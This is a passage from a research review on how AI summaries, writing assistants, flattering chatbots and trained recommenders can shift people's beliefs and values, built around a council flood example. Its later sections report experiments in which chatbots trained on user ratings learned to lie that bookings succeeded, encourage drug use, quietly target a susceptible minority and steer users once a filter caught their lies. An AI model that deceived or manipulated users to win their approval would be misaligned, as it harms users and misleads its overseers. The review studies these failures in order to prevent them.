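Taking only box B looks better when q is above two thirds. In the second study, participants who faced an AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly too low to justify giving up the dollar even on this reasoning. Some will have estimated it higher, but those who took one box and those who took both held similar views about accuracy, so belief in the AI's accuracy does not by itself explain who gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado think people also differed in whether they treated their final choice as linked to the one they had expected to make.

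Predictions from human experts also had this effect. In a study with everyday stories, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 11% of cases when nobody had predicted their behaviour, 27% when an AI had and 37% when a human expert had. But Narayanan and colleagues found that an AI's kidney predictions had more influence than a doctor's. People may trust AI with survival statistics but still think that a human expert is a better judge of character.

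In the last study, participants played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, so the AI always predicted one box for some people and two for others. Players whose AI always predicted two boxes gradually switched to taking both, which made the AI look more accurate. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, though the predictions never changed. This is performative prediction, in which behaviour moves towards the forecast.

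A model that predicts how the council will vote might create this problem, but one that predicts floods would not. If councillors hear that the model has already predicted how they will vote, some may stop seriously considering the other plan, even though they like it no less than before.

### Asking people before they see the forecast

If people are most open to influence while they are still working out what they think, it may help to have them judge before they see a forecast. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence for this. The researchers told participants that an AI model had worked out what mattered to them when allocating kidneys, but the researchers had chosen the message at random.

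In the first study, 91 people made ten choices between a patient with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependent children. They then read either that they cared a lot about life expectancy or that they cared a lot about dependants, and made the same ten choices again. The messages had no detectable effect.

In the second study, 322 people got the message before making any kidney choices. Those who read that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56% of their choices, compared with 45% in a group that got no message (p = 0.056). Those who read that they cared more about dependants favoured life expectancy in 40% of their choices (p = 0.31 compared with no message). Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard, though the first came close. Asking people straight away whether they agreed with the message did not clearly strengthen its effect,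 and people asked this after a message about dependants favoured life expectancy slightly more than the group with no message.

If the effect is real, a false belief about their own values led people to change their weights. The timing may explain why the effect appeared only in the second study, since people in the first had already settled on a rule for deciding. But the second study also used more varied patients and blunter messages, which could also explain the difference. Only a larger experiment that changed nothing but the order could show that judging first protects people.

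Asking first also helps because people know things about their own judgements that a forecaster doesn't. Chen and colleagues used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In the 551 cases where the member later rated the film, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained.

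Members might have remembered their guesses and rated films to match. To check this, the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier but later reported as unseen. The new guesses couldn't have influenced the old ratings, yet the two still had a correlation of 0.67. Members had no advantage over the algorithms on old films with many ratings, where the algorithms did as well or better. But if a displayed prediction pulls people's answers towards itself, a site that shows its prediction first will lose some of the information that only the member has.

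The members ignored 98.8% of the site's requests for a guess, which suggests that people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance. A council has fewer decisions to make and more reason to answer, but its members would have to judge possible consequences, because they would not yet have read the forecast. Before they learn that plan A would mean giving up 30 homes, the councillors could say how many homes they would give up to prevent a death. They could then compare that number with the one their vote implies, which would be more informative than asking them afterwards whether the forecast had influenced them.

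## Experiments with language models that summarise and advise

A language model gives its forecasts in prose, so it has to choose which facts to include, which to put first and how strongly to word them. A numerical risk score leaves much less room for such choices.

In some experiments, researchers told a model to argue for one side of an issue and measured how much people's views changed. They show how persuasive a model's writing can be, but they don't test an arrangement in which AI forecasts and people judge, because a forecaster's makers would ask it only to inform. A better test is whether people change their judgements after reading the output of a model that nobody asked to persuade them.

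### How models change the tone of a text

Several web browsers can now summarise the page a reader has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 such summaries of 13,777 American news articles, produced by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in its summary and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

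The summaries were usually calmer than the articles.

| Tone | Articles with this tone whose summaries had less of it | Articles without this tone whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers toned down anger more than fear. Suppose the residents who would lose their homes under plan A write angry letters to the council, while those most at risk of drowning write frightened ones. A summariser that behaved like these browsers could keep every fact in the letters and still give the council a weaker impression of the first group's feelings than of the second's.

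The browsers also treated the two American parties differently. They toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans, but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how the articles expressed their views. If so, a summariser can favour one side without any political aim, by softening a style of writing that side uses more.

Models can shift a text's tone in either direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of a text in 26.42% of cases and favoured its earlier parts in 10.12%. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the most common change to Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. But *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan) found that AI summaries of hotel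 reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for low-rated hotels.

A summary can also mislead through what it selects. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake ones, because the algorithms pick out themes that many reviews share and fake reviews tend to resemble each other. If a council used a similar tool on residents' letters, the summary might mostly reflect the views of whichever campaign had handed out a template, and checking it for loaded words wouldn't reveal the problem.

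### Whether readers choose differently

Alessa and colleagues also had 70 people read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers call this a 32% increase, but the difference is 32 percentage points, so readers of the summaries were about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy.

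The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples in which the model had drastically changed the tone. It also can't show whether a summary changed what readers believed about a product or how much they cared about each feature. If a summary leaves out a complaint about battery life, readers get a different impression of the product and could choose differently without caring any more or less about batteries.

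Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closer to testing the split. They asked 1,912 Americans to read factually accurate summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher or from a liberal or conservative perspective. After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

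| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o as historian and teacher | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o with a liberal perspective | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with a conservative perspective | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The model given no instruction to take a side moved opinions about half as far as the one with liberal instructions. An effect of 0.14 is small, but it could matter in a close vote. If opinions followed a bell curve and a town was evenly divided, a shift of that size would raise support for one side from 50% to about 56%. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal slant to many similar events, so its effects on different readers would probably not cancel out.

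The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. When the researchers looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the ordinary AI summaries had no detectable effect on any group, and a further statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect. The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, because Wikipedia's editors had to select and arrange facts too. Two accurate accounts of a strike can include different facts, so part of the shift may have come from what readers learned.

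In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. Compared with seeing no summary, reading about benefits made attitudes more favourable (*d* = 0.25) and reading about harms made them less favourable (*d* = −0.27). Only the summaries about harms reliably changed support for policies (*d* = −0.23) or what people intended to do (*d* = −0.21). A summary's position on the page can also matter.

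These summaries took a side by design, but the researchers also varied where they appeared on the page while keeping the text the same. A summary about harms lowered attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle (*d* = −0.17). Placement had no reliable effect on policy support or intentions. This resembles opening the flood report with lives rather than homes, but people may have been more likely to read a summary at the top, in which case they would have learned more from it and their weights need not have changed.

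### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A councillor might also use a language model to draft a speech or a statement of reasons. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for or against social media. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their writing and their answers to a survey afterwards.

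*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments that several members of that team later ran, with 2,582 participants in total. In one of them, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, and another got suggestions from an AI assistant that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who got suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

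A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. The information in the arguments therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole shift, although people may have paid less attention to a list than to phrases that appeared while they typed.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier views towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. This shows that individuals changed their stated views, but the researchers did not follow up with them.

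*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen even to people who accept only ideas they agree with. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but the process would fit query theory, in which the reasons that come to mind first help to form a preference. A councillor might agree with every reason in her speech and still have reached a different view if she had thought of the reasons herself.

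All these assistants had instructions to favour one side, so the effects are a poor guide to what a forecaster would do by accident. The experiments also don't show how long the effects last. Persuasion by AI can have lasting effects on beliefs, as in a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, cited by Shu and colleagues, on "durably reducing conspiracy beliefs" through dialogues with an AI. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so someone could give it up without changing any of their values.

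### Advice that flatters the user

Advice is harder to fit into the split between predicting and judging than a summary is, because people often ask an adviser to do both. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend might ask a chatbot what would happen if they apologised, which is a request for a forecast. They might also ask whether they were in the right, which is for the valuer to judge.

Many chatbots are sycophantic: they tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. The answers also increased people's trust in the chatbot and dependence on it. *When the market asks no price* reports that the study found leading models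 50% more sycophantic than humans, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

A person who no longer wants to apologise to a friend after a quarrel may now believe that the friend started it (a belief change) or may care less about the friendship (a weight change). Measuring willingness to apologise can't separate the two. Flattery can also distort a forecast directly. To match the user's hopes, a chatbot might predict that the friend will soon calm down, but later events could at least expose that mistake.

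Flattery can push people in different directions. *When the market asks no price* describes another test, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If two councillors disagreed about the flood plans, a model could tell each of them that they were right and make both more certain. The council's average weight would stay the same, so a study that compared only averages would miss the effect.

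People are also bad at noticing this kind of influence. The Transmitter reports that participants in experiments trusted sycophantic answers more and often described the models as "objective" or "fair". Most people who wrote with the biased assistants also considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Asking councillors whether a report seemed neutral would therefore be a poor test of whether it was. If the makers trained the model on the councillors' approval, they could make the problem worse.

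### Rewriting a text without changing its facts

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested how a text's framing affects the decisions of language models. Their results don't measure how people respond, but the rewrites show how much a forecaster could vary its prose without changing the facts it set out to report. Starting from 24,070 dilemmas about morality, medicine, law and personal obligations, they used three kinds of rewrite:

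- **Value-tinted wording** brings out a particular value without naming it. A post with a harmful ideology can become "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- **A change of time horizon** describes what an option would do this week or what it would do in the long run.
- **Vivid wording** makes an action more concrete. "Censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

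A flood forecaster could use all three. It could describe the 200 homes as a community or as private property, stress the months of demolition or the decades of protection afterwards, and write either that bulldozers would flatten the houses or that the plan requires their removal.

The researchers counted how often a rewrite reversed a model's decision. Models sometimes change their answers after any rewording, so the researchers compared that rate with the rate for a plain paraphrase. The table gives simple averages across three small models.

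| Rewrite | Decisions reversed by the rewrite | Decisions reversed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted wording | 41.1% | 20.3% |
| Change of time horizon | 30.4% | 19.7% |
| Vivid wording | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Value-tinted wording reversed about twice as many decisions as a paraphrase did, while vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Hwang and colleagues designed each rewrite to favour the option the model had originally rejected, so accidental slants would probably reverse fewer decisions.

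The rewrites also may not all have kept the facts the same. For example, someone could agree that a post is a contested idea but deny that it is unsafe for people. Words that bring out a value often imply a factual claim, so a forecaster that used them might change its readers' beliefs as well as the weight they give to different values. The ranking of the rewrites and the size of their effects may also differ for people, who may respond much more strongly to a vivid description than these models did.

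### Whether warnings and instructions help

In the experiment with 1,097 people, the researchers told some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. People who know that a source is biased may still not know how far to correct for it, or which of their reasons came from it.

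Showing people the model's values might help them judge its suggestions. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested this with 149 people from India and the United States, who wrote short pieces with suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers had asked the model 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as trust and religion, and showed some participants charts of its answers. They measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

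Reliance averaged 0.364 among people who saw no charts and 0.238, about a third lower, among those who saw them at the start. Two other groups answered the questions themselves first, then saw either the AI's answers alone or a comparison with their own. Their reliance was not clearly lower, although the researchers had expected the comparison to reduce reliance most.

The positive result is less certain than it looks. The statistical test appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which counts 158 texts instead of 79 people. If each person relied on the AI equally in both texts, the result would miss the threshold the researchers had set.

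The experiment also measured how much AI text people used, but not whether their views changed. This matters because people in the autocomplete experiments changed their views without accepting any text. Relying less on the AI also isn't always good for a forecaster's readers. A council that saw a chart of the model's values might trust the whole report less and ignore accurate flood figures along with any slant.

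Changing the model has had mixed results too. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to make models more faithful, and none worked in every case. In the earlier version of their study, they had one model summarise the beginning, middle and end of each review separately. The summaries covered more of the text, but the share that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Making negative words less likely reduced the share of summaries that changed the sentiment only from 14.5% to 13.6%, and raised the share that favoured the beginning to 18.4%. These small models are now well behind the best, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

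A forecaster's makers could also predict how a wording will affect readers before they publish it. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) describes an advertising example in which models and 55 people judged what a framing would lead customers to believe about a product. One model, GPT-5.2, gave estimates very close to the people's average. The makers could use such estimates to reject misleading reports, but the study used them to find framings that served the seller. The estimates concerned beliefs, so they don't show that a model can predict a change in weights.

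### An experiment that would measure values before and after

None of the experiments described here measured people's values before and after a model described the same consequences accurately in different frames. The autocomplete researchers took a measurement weeks in advance, but their assistant was deliberately biased. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured people's judgements before and after they saw an AI's answers, but the task was to say whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy.

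An experiment on the flood plans could combine these features:

1. Two weeks beforehand, researchers ask participants to make a series of choices that reveal how many homes they would give up to prevent one death. If the answer is *h*, their weight on deaths in the flood example is *w* = *h*/(*h* + 10), so 30 homes gives 0.75.
2. A model with instructions only to inform writes several reports on the same two plans. One opens with lives, another opens with homes, and a third is a bare table. Independent checkers confirm that all three contain the same facts, and the researchers assign them at random.
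3. After reading, participants say what they expect each plan to do and how sure they are. The questions include things the report leaves out, such as whether families would find new homes nearby.
4. Participants choose a plan, then make new choices between deaths and homes in which the researchers state every consequence.
5. A month later, without seeing the report again, participants answer similar questions about the flood plans and about a road scheme.

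Differences at the third step would show belief change. If the reports led to different trade-offs at the fourth step, even though everyone was given the same consequences, that would be good evidence of a weight change. A difference that remained a month later, especially in choices about the road, would suggest a lasting value change. Some participants should skip the first step, because stating a trade-off in advance might protect people from the report's influence.

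The experiment would need about 800 people for each report to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found. If people's earlier answers correlated at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut this to about 410. The follow-up would need more people, because some would drop out and the effect would probably have faded.

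## Simulations and training experiments

Researchers have trained AI systems on simulated people to study whether a system would learn to write the reports that change its readers' values most. Experiments on real people can show how much a report changes its readers' values, but not what a system would learn to write. The simulated people's preferences or ratings respond to what the system does, and the results depend on the rules the researchers chose for them. Most of these systems are recommenders or chatbots rather than forecasters.

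### Early simulations of recommenders

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They pointed out that an incentive can exist without a system ever finding it, and built very small tests to see which training methods let a system find it.

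In one test, a program forecasts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Programs with ordinary training did not take advantage of this. The researchers then added a method that repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of programs with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to make the false forecast, although the scoring rule was the same. Bengio and colleagues ban choosing between versions of a forecaster by how well they do in use, and this result supports that ban.

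Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different program benefited from its influence. This largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that picks 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. One type of user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing article these users see raises their chance of clicking on left-wing ones later, up to 75%.

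The recommender learned to spend about a quarter of the series identifying which side a user was on, and the next quarter mostly showing articles from the opposite side. This made the user more partisan, and the recommender could then show them articles from their own side. For the left-wing user above, showing eight right-wing articles would lose about 2.4 expected clicks. If those articles raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the last 15 articles would bring about five extra clicks. The recommender used this strategy on every type of user except the centrist.

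The polarising effect was an assumption, loosely based on studies of social media. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so their result doesn't show which of these a system would learn to change. But their definition of tampering is useful for forecasters. A system exploits tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. The makers of a flood forecaster could train a second copy on simulated councils with fixed weights and compare the two copies' reports.

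### Predicting and penalising changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether designers can predict, before releasing a recommender, how it will change users' preferences, and whether they can train it to avoid those changes.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from records of what the user had seen and chosen. Before training, they assumed a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They used this rule to turn each estimate into a predicted choice, and adjusted the network until its predictions fit the real choices. To estimate how a new recommender would affect people, they had it pick some items, simulated the user's choice, added both to the history and repeated the process.

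To tell which changes were unwanted, they then chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts.

Let r(now) be the total score of the chosen items according to the user's preferences at the time. Let r(initial) and r(natural) be the scores of the same items according to the two reference points. The penalty for each reference point is the amount by which r(now) exceeds its score. If the designers subtract a third of each penalty, the objective becomes

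r(now) − ⅓[r(now) − r(initial)] − ⅓[r(now) − r(natural)] = ⅓[r(now) + r(initial) + r(natural)]

The penalty therefore amounts to having two other versions of the user score the same items, with equal weight. Because it doesn't measure how far preferences have moved, a recommender could change someone's preferences a great deal without penalty, as long as the items it led them to choose would also have pleased the other two versions.

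In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and even more consistently near 270°. Consistent users give higher scores, so a recommender can score higher by shifting users' preferences to 270°.

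The researchers trained short-sighted recommenders, which consider only the next choice, and far-sighted ones, which consider the whole series. The table gives average total scores.

| Whose preferences score the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Far-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
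| The user's initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted system scored highest when judged by users' preferences at the time. But when judged by users' initial preferences, the items it led them to choose scored zero on average. Adding the penalty lowered the first score by about 30% and raised the second to 6.21.

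The short-sighted system also moved people towards 270°, but less strongly, so removing foresight only reduced the problem. Foresight helped once the objective included the other two versions of the user. The far-sighted system with the penalty did much better than the short-sighted one by both reference points.

The three scores add up to about 16 for this system and 6 for the far-sighted system without the penalty. The difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained this system to maximise that total. The items it chose also suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their tastes at the time (5.28). That may be good for users whom a recommender has manipulated. But if a council had decided to give deaths more weight after meeting bereaved families, the same tendency would produce reports that suit its earlier view.

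### How much depends on the simulated user

Carroll and colleagues took their rule for how preferences change from an economic theory in which people adopt whatever preferences they expect to be convenient. If a feed is full of one kind of item, simulated users expect more of it and gradually come to like it. The researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by changing people's preferences, so we can't use their results to estimate how much real recommenders shift people's tastes.

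The method for estimating preferences needs fewer assumptions, because the network learns from users' choices how their preferences change. But the researchers still have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they acknowledge that several different sets of preferences might predict exactly the same choices. In the simulation, they could compare the network's estimates with the true preferences, and the estimates were nearly as good as possible even when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. They could not make this comparison with real people, and a network that saw only a council's votes could easily mistake a change in beliefs for a change in weights.

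The network also overestimated the scores of the far-sighted system without the penalty. It estimated a score of 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, when the true score was −1.09. A designer who released any system with an estimated score above zero would therefore have approved this harmful one. The network still ranked the systems correctly, and a recommender trained entirely on its simulated users did nearly as well as one trained on the true ones.

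The random recommender is also a questionable standard of what is natural. In this simulation, it moved people towards 80°, away from where the trained recommenders moved them. The equivalent for a forecaster would be a report with its contents in random order, but the material common to every version might still shift councillors' weights.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A recommender can influence people only by choosing items, whereas a language model also chooses its words. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in almost every case before this training, and mostly used the same model to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked to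 the simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
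- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models from another family. The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did no more harm than with one or two steps. A single rating straight after a reply was therefore enough for the model to learn these behaviours, without any long plan.

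Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so and the rest preferring responsible advice. The model learned to encourage drug use among the 2% and to give everyone else responsible advice. It distinguished the susceptible users by hints in their background, and the result held even when the descriptions no longer called them gullible.

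Suppose a forecaster is trained on ratings from 1,000 councils, and slanted reports raise the ratings of only 20 of them. The forecaster could learn to slant reports for those 20 and write plainly for the rest. A test of average effects would probably miss this slanting. If it shifted the weights of 2% of readers by half of the typical spread, the average shift would be only 0.01 of that spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, a trial would need about 157,000 readers for each version of the report.

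Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on models trained on susceptible users. The models often scored no worse than before training, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Having one model write out its reasoning before it replied was not much help either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

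In the experiments, models learned through training to earn good ratings, but not always by changing what people value. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the political users already held their opinions. The false booking confirmations changed what users believed. The clearest candidate for a change in how much weight users give a consideration is the attempt to talk them out of a trip. One reply asked whether the user was sure about going to New York "with this weather". The weather might really be bad, and the user might already know it, but the question could still lead the user to give it more weight.

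The researchers tried to fix the model by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. A checker that looks for false statements will tend to miss influence that doesn't depend on them, which is the kind that matters most for an honest forecaster. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but otherwise didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

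All of these users were simulated, and simulated users can be misleading. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared people with a widely used kind of simulated user, a language model given a written description of a person to imitate. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the people and more like one another. Training on them could exaggerate how much flattery is rewarded and, because they vary less, could also hide a susceptible minority. But *PRISM-X* also found that features that predict people's approval are present in real rating data, and that training amplifies them.

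Later work suggests that the general problem remains in longer conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on the scores of a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply. The scores kept rising, but a separate measure of quality improved at first and then fell. This happened whether the researchers rewarded single replies or the average over a conversation. Quality stayed high when they added penalties for the tricks the model had found, such as asking several questions at once. Developers of a forecaster could also penalise known tricks of layout or wording, but someone would have to recognise each trick first.

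*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a slower version of the problem called "preference laundering". A system that learns what each person wants could gradually shift those wants towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. The paper argues for this risk rather than demonstrating it experimentally, but the 2% finding shows that training can produce the kind of targeting that preference laundering would require.

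### Asking for a rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to when people give their ratings. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot straight after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. The paper proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating, a method it calls hindsight simulation.

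Their theory compares two values. Let *s* be a state that the world might be in after the conversation, *z* the person's state of mind and θ their preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility the person can expect from then on. The two values are

foresight value = Σₛ b(s|z) EU(s, z; θ)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) EU(s, z; θ)

The first uses b(s|z), the person's beliefs after the conversation. The second uses P(s), which comes from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. Both use the same preferences θ.

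Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the sets has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure of this, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The truth would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the lie. If the customer gives the rating after finding out that the set lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 and training favours the truth.

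The simulation can help even if it comes from the chatbot's own model and is inaccurate. Suppose that model wrongly gives the set a 30% chance of having 8K. The lie is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the truth. The chatbot can't raise the 30% by lying, because the makers don't include the conversation in the world model's input.

An inaccurate world model can still do harm. If it gave the set a 60% chance, the lie would be worth 0.2 and training would favour it. Keeping the simulation separate removes the reward for misleading people about an outcome, but training can still favour an option that the simulation happens to overrate.

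Liang and colleagues also worked out how far ahead a simulation has to look. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the best and worst possible rewards at any step differ by R, then stopping after N steps changes a comparison between two systems by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only the error from stopping early, and an inaccurate simulation adds further error.

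### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants or online courses. In each task, the user chooses one of three options or turns them all down. The chatbot can see a table listing each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The user can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback.

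The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. An option that meets it scores

lowest price of any suitable option ÷ price paid

If the cheapest television that plays 3D films costs $1,475 and the user buys one for $1,807, the score is 0.82.

The table shows the shopping results for one of the trained chatbots, Llama-2-7B. The evaluators in the last two rows learned only about the item they had bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight.

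| When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect satisfaction but poor purchases, with an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training on feedback given after customers saw simulated outcomes made the average positive, and outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own, less accurate model worked nearly as well as those from the larger one. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering utility, and hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

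An average of 0.18 is far from the maximum of 1. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who sees that this model has adjustable racks will be satisfied, because the evaluator doesn't learn that the cheaper one has them too. A council that saw only the simulated results of its chosen plan would have the same problem. The researchers also tested full hindsight, in which the evaluator learns about every option, and this brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

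### The study with real customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

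| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

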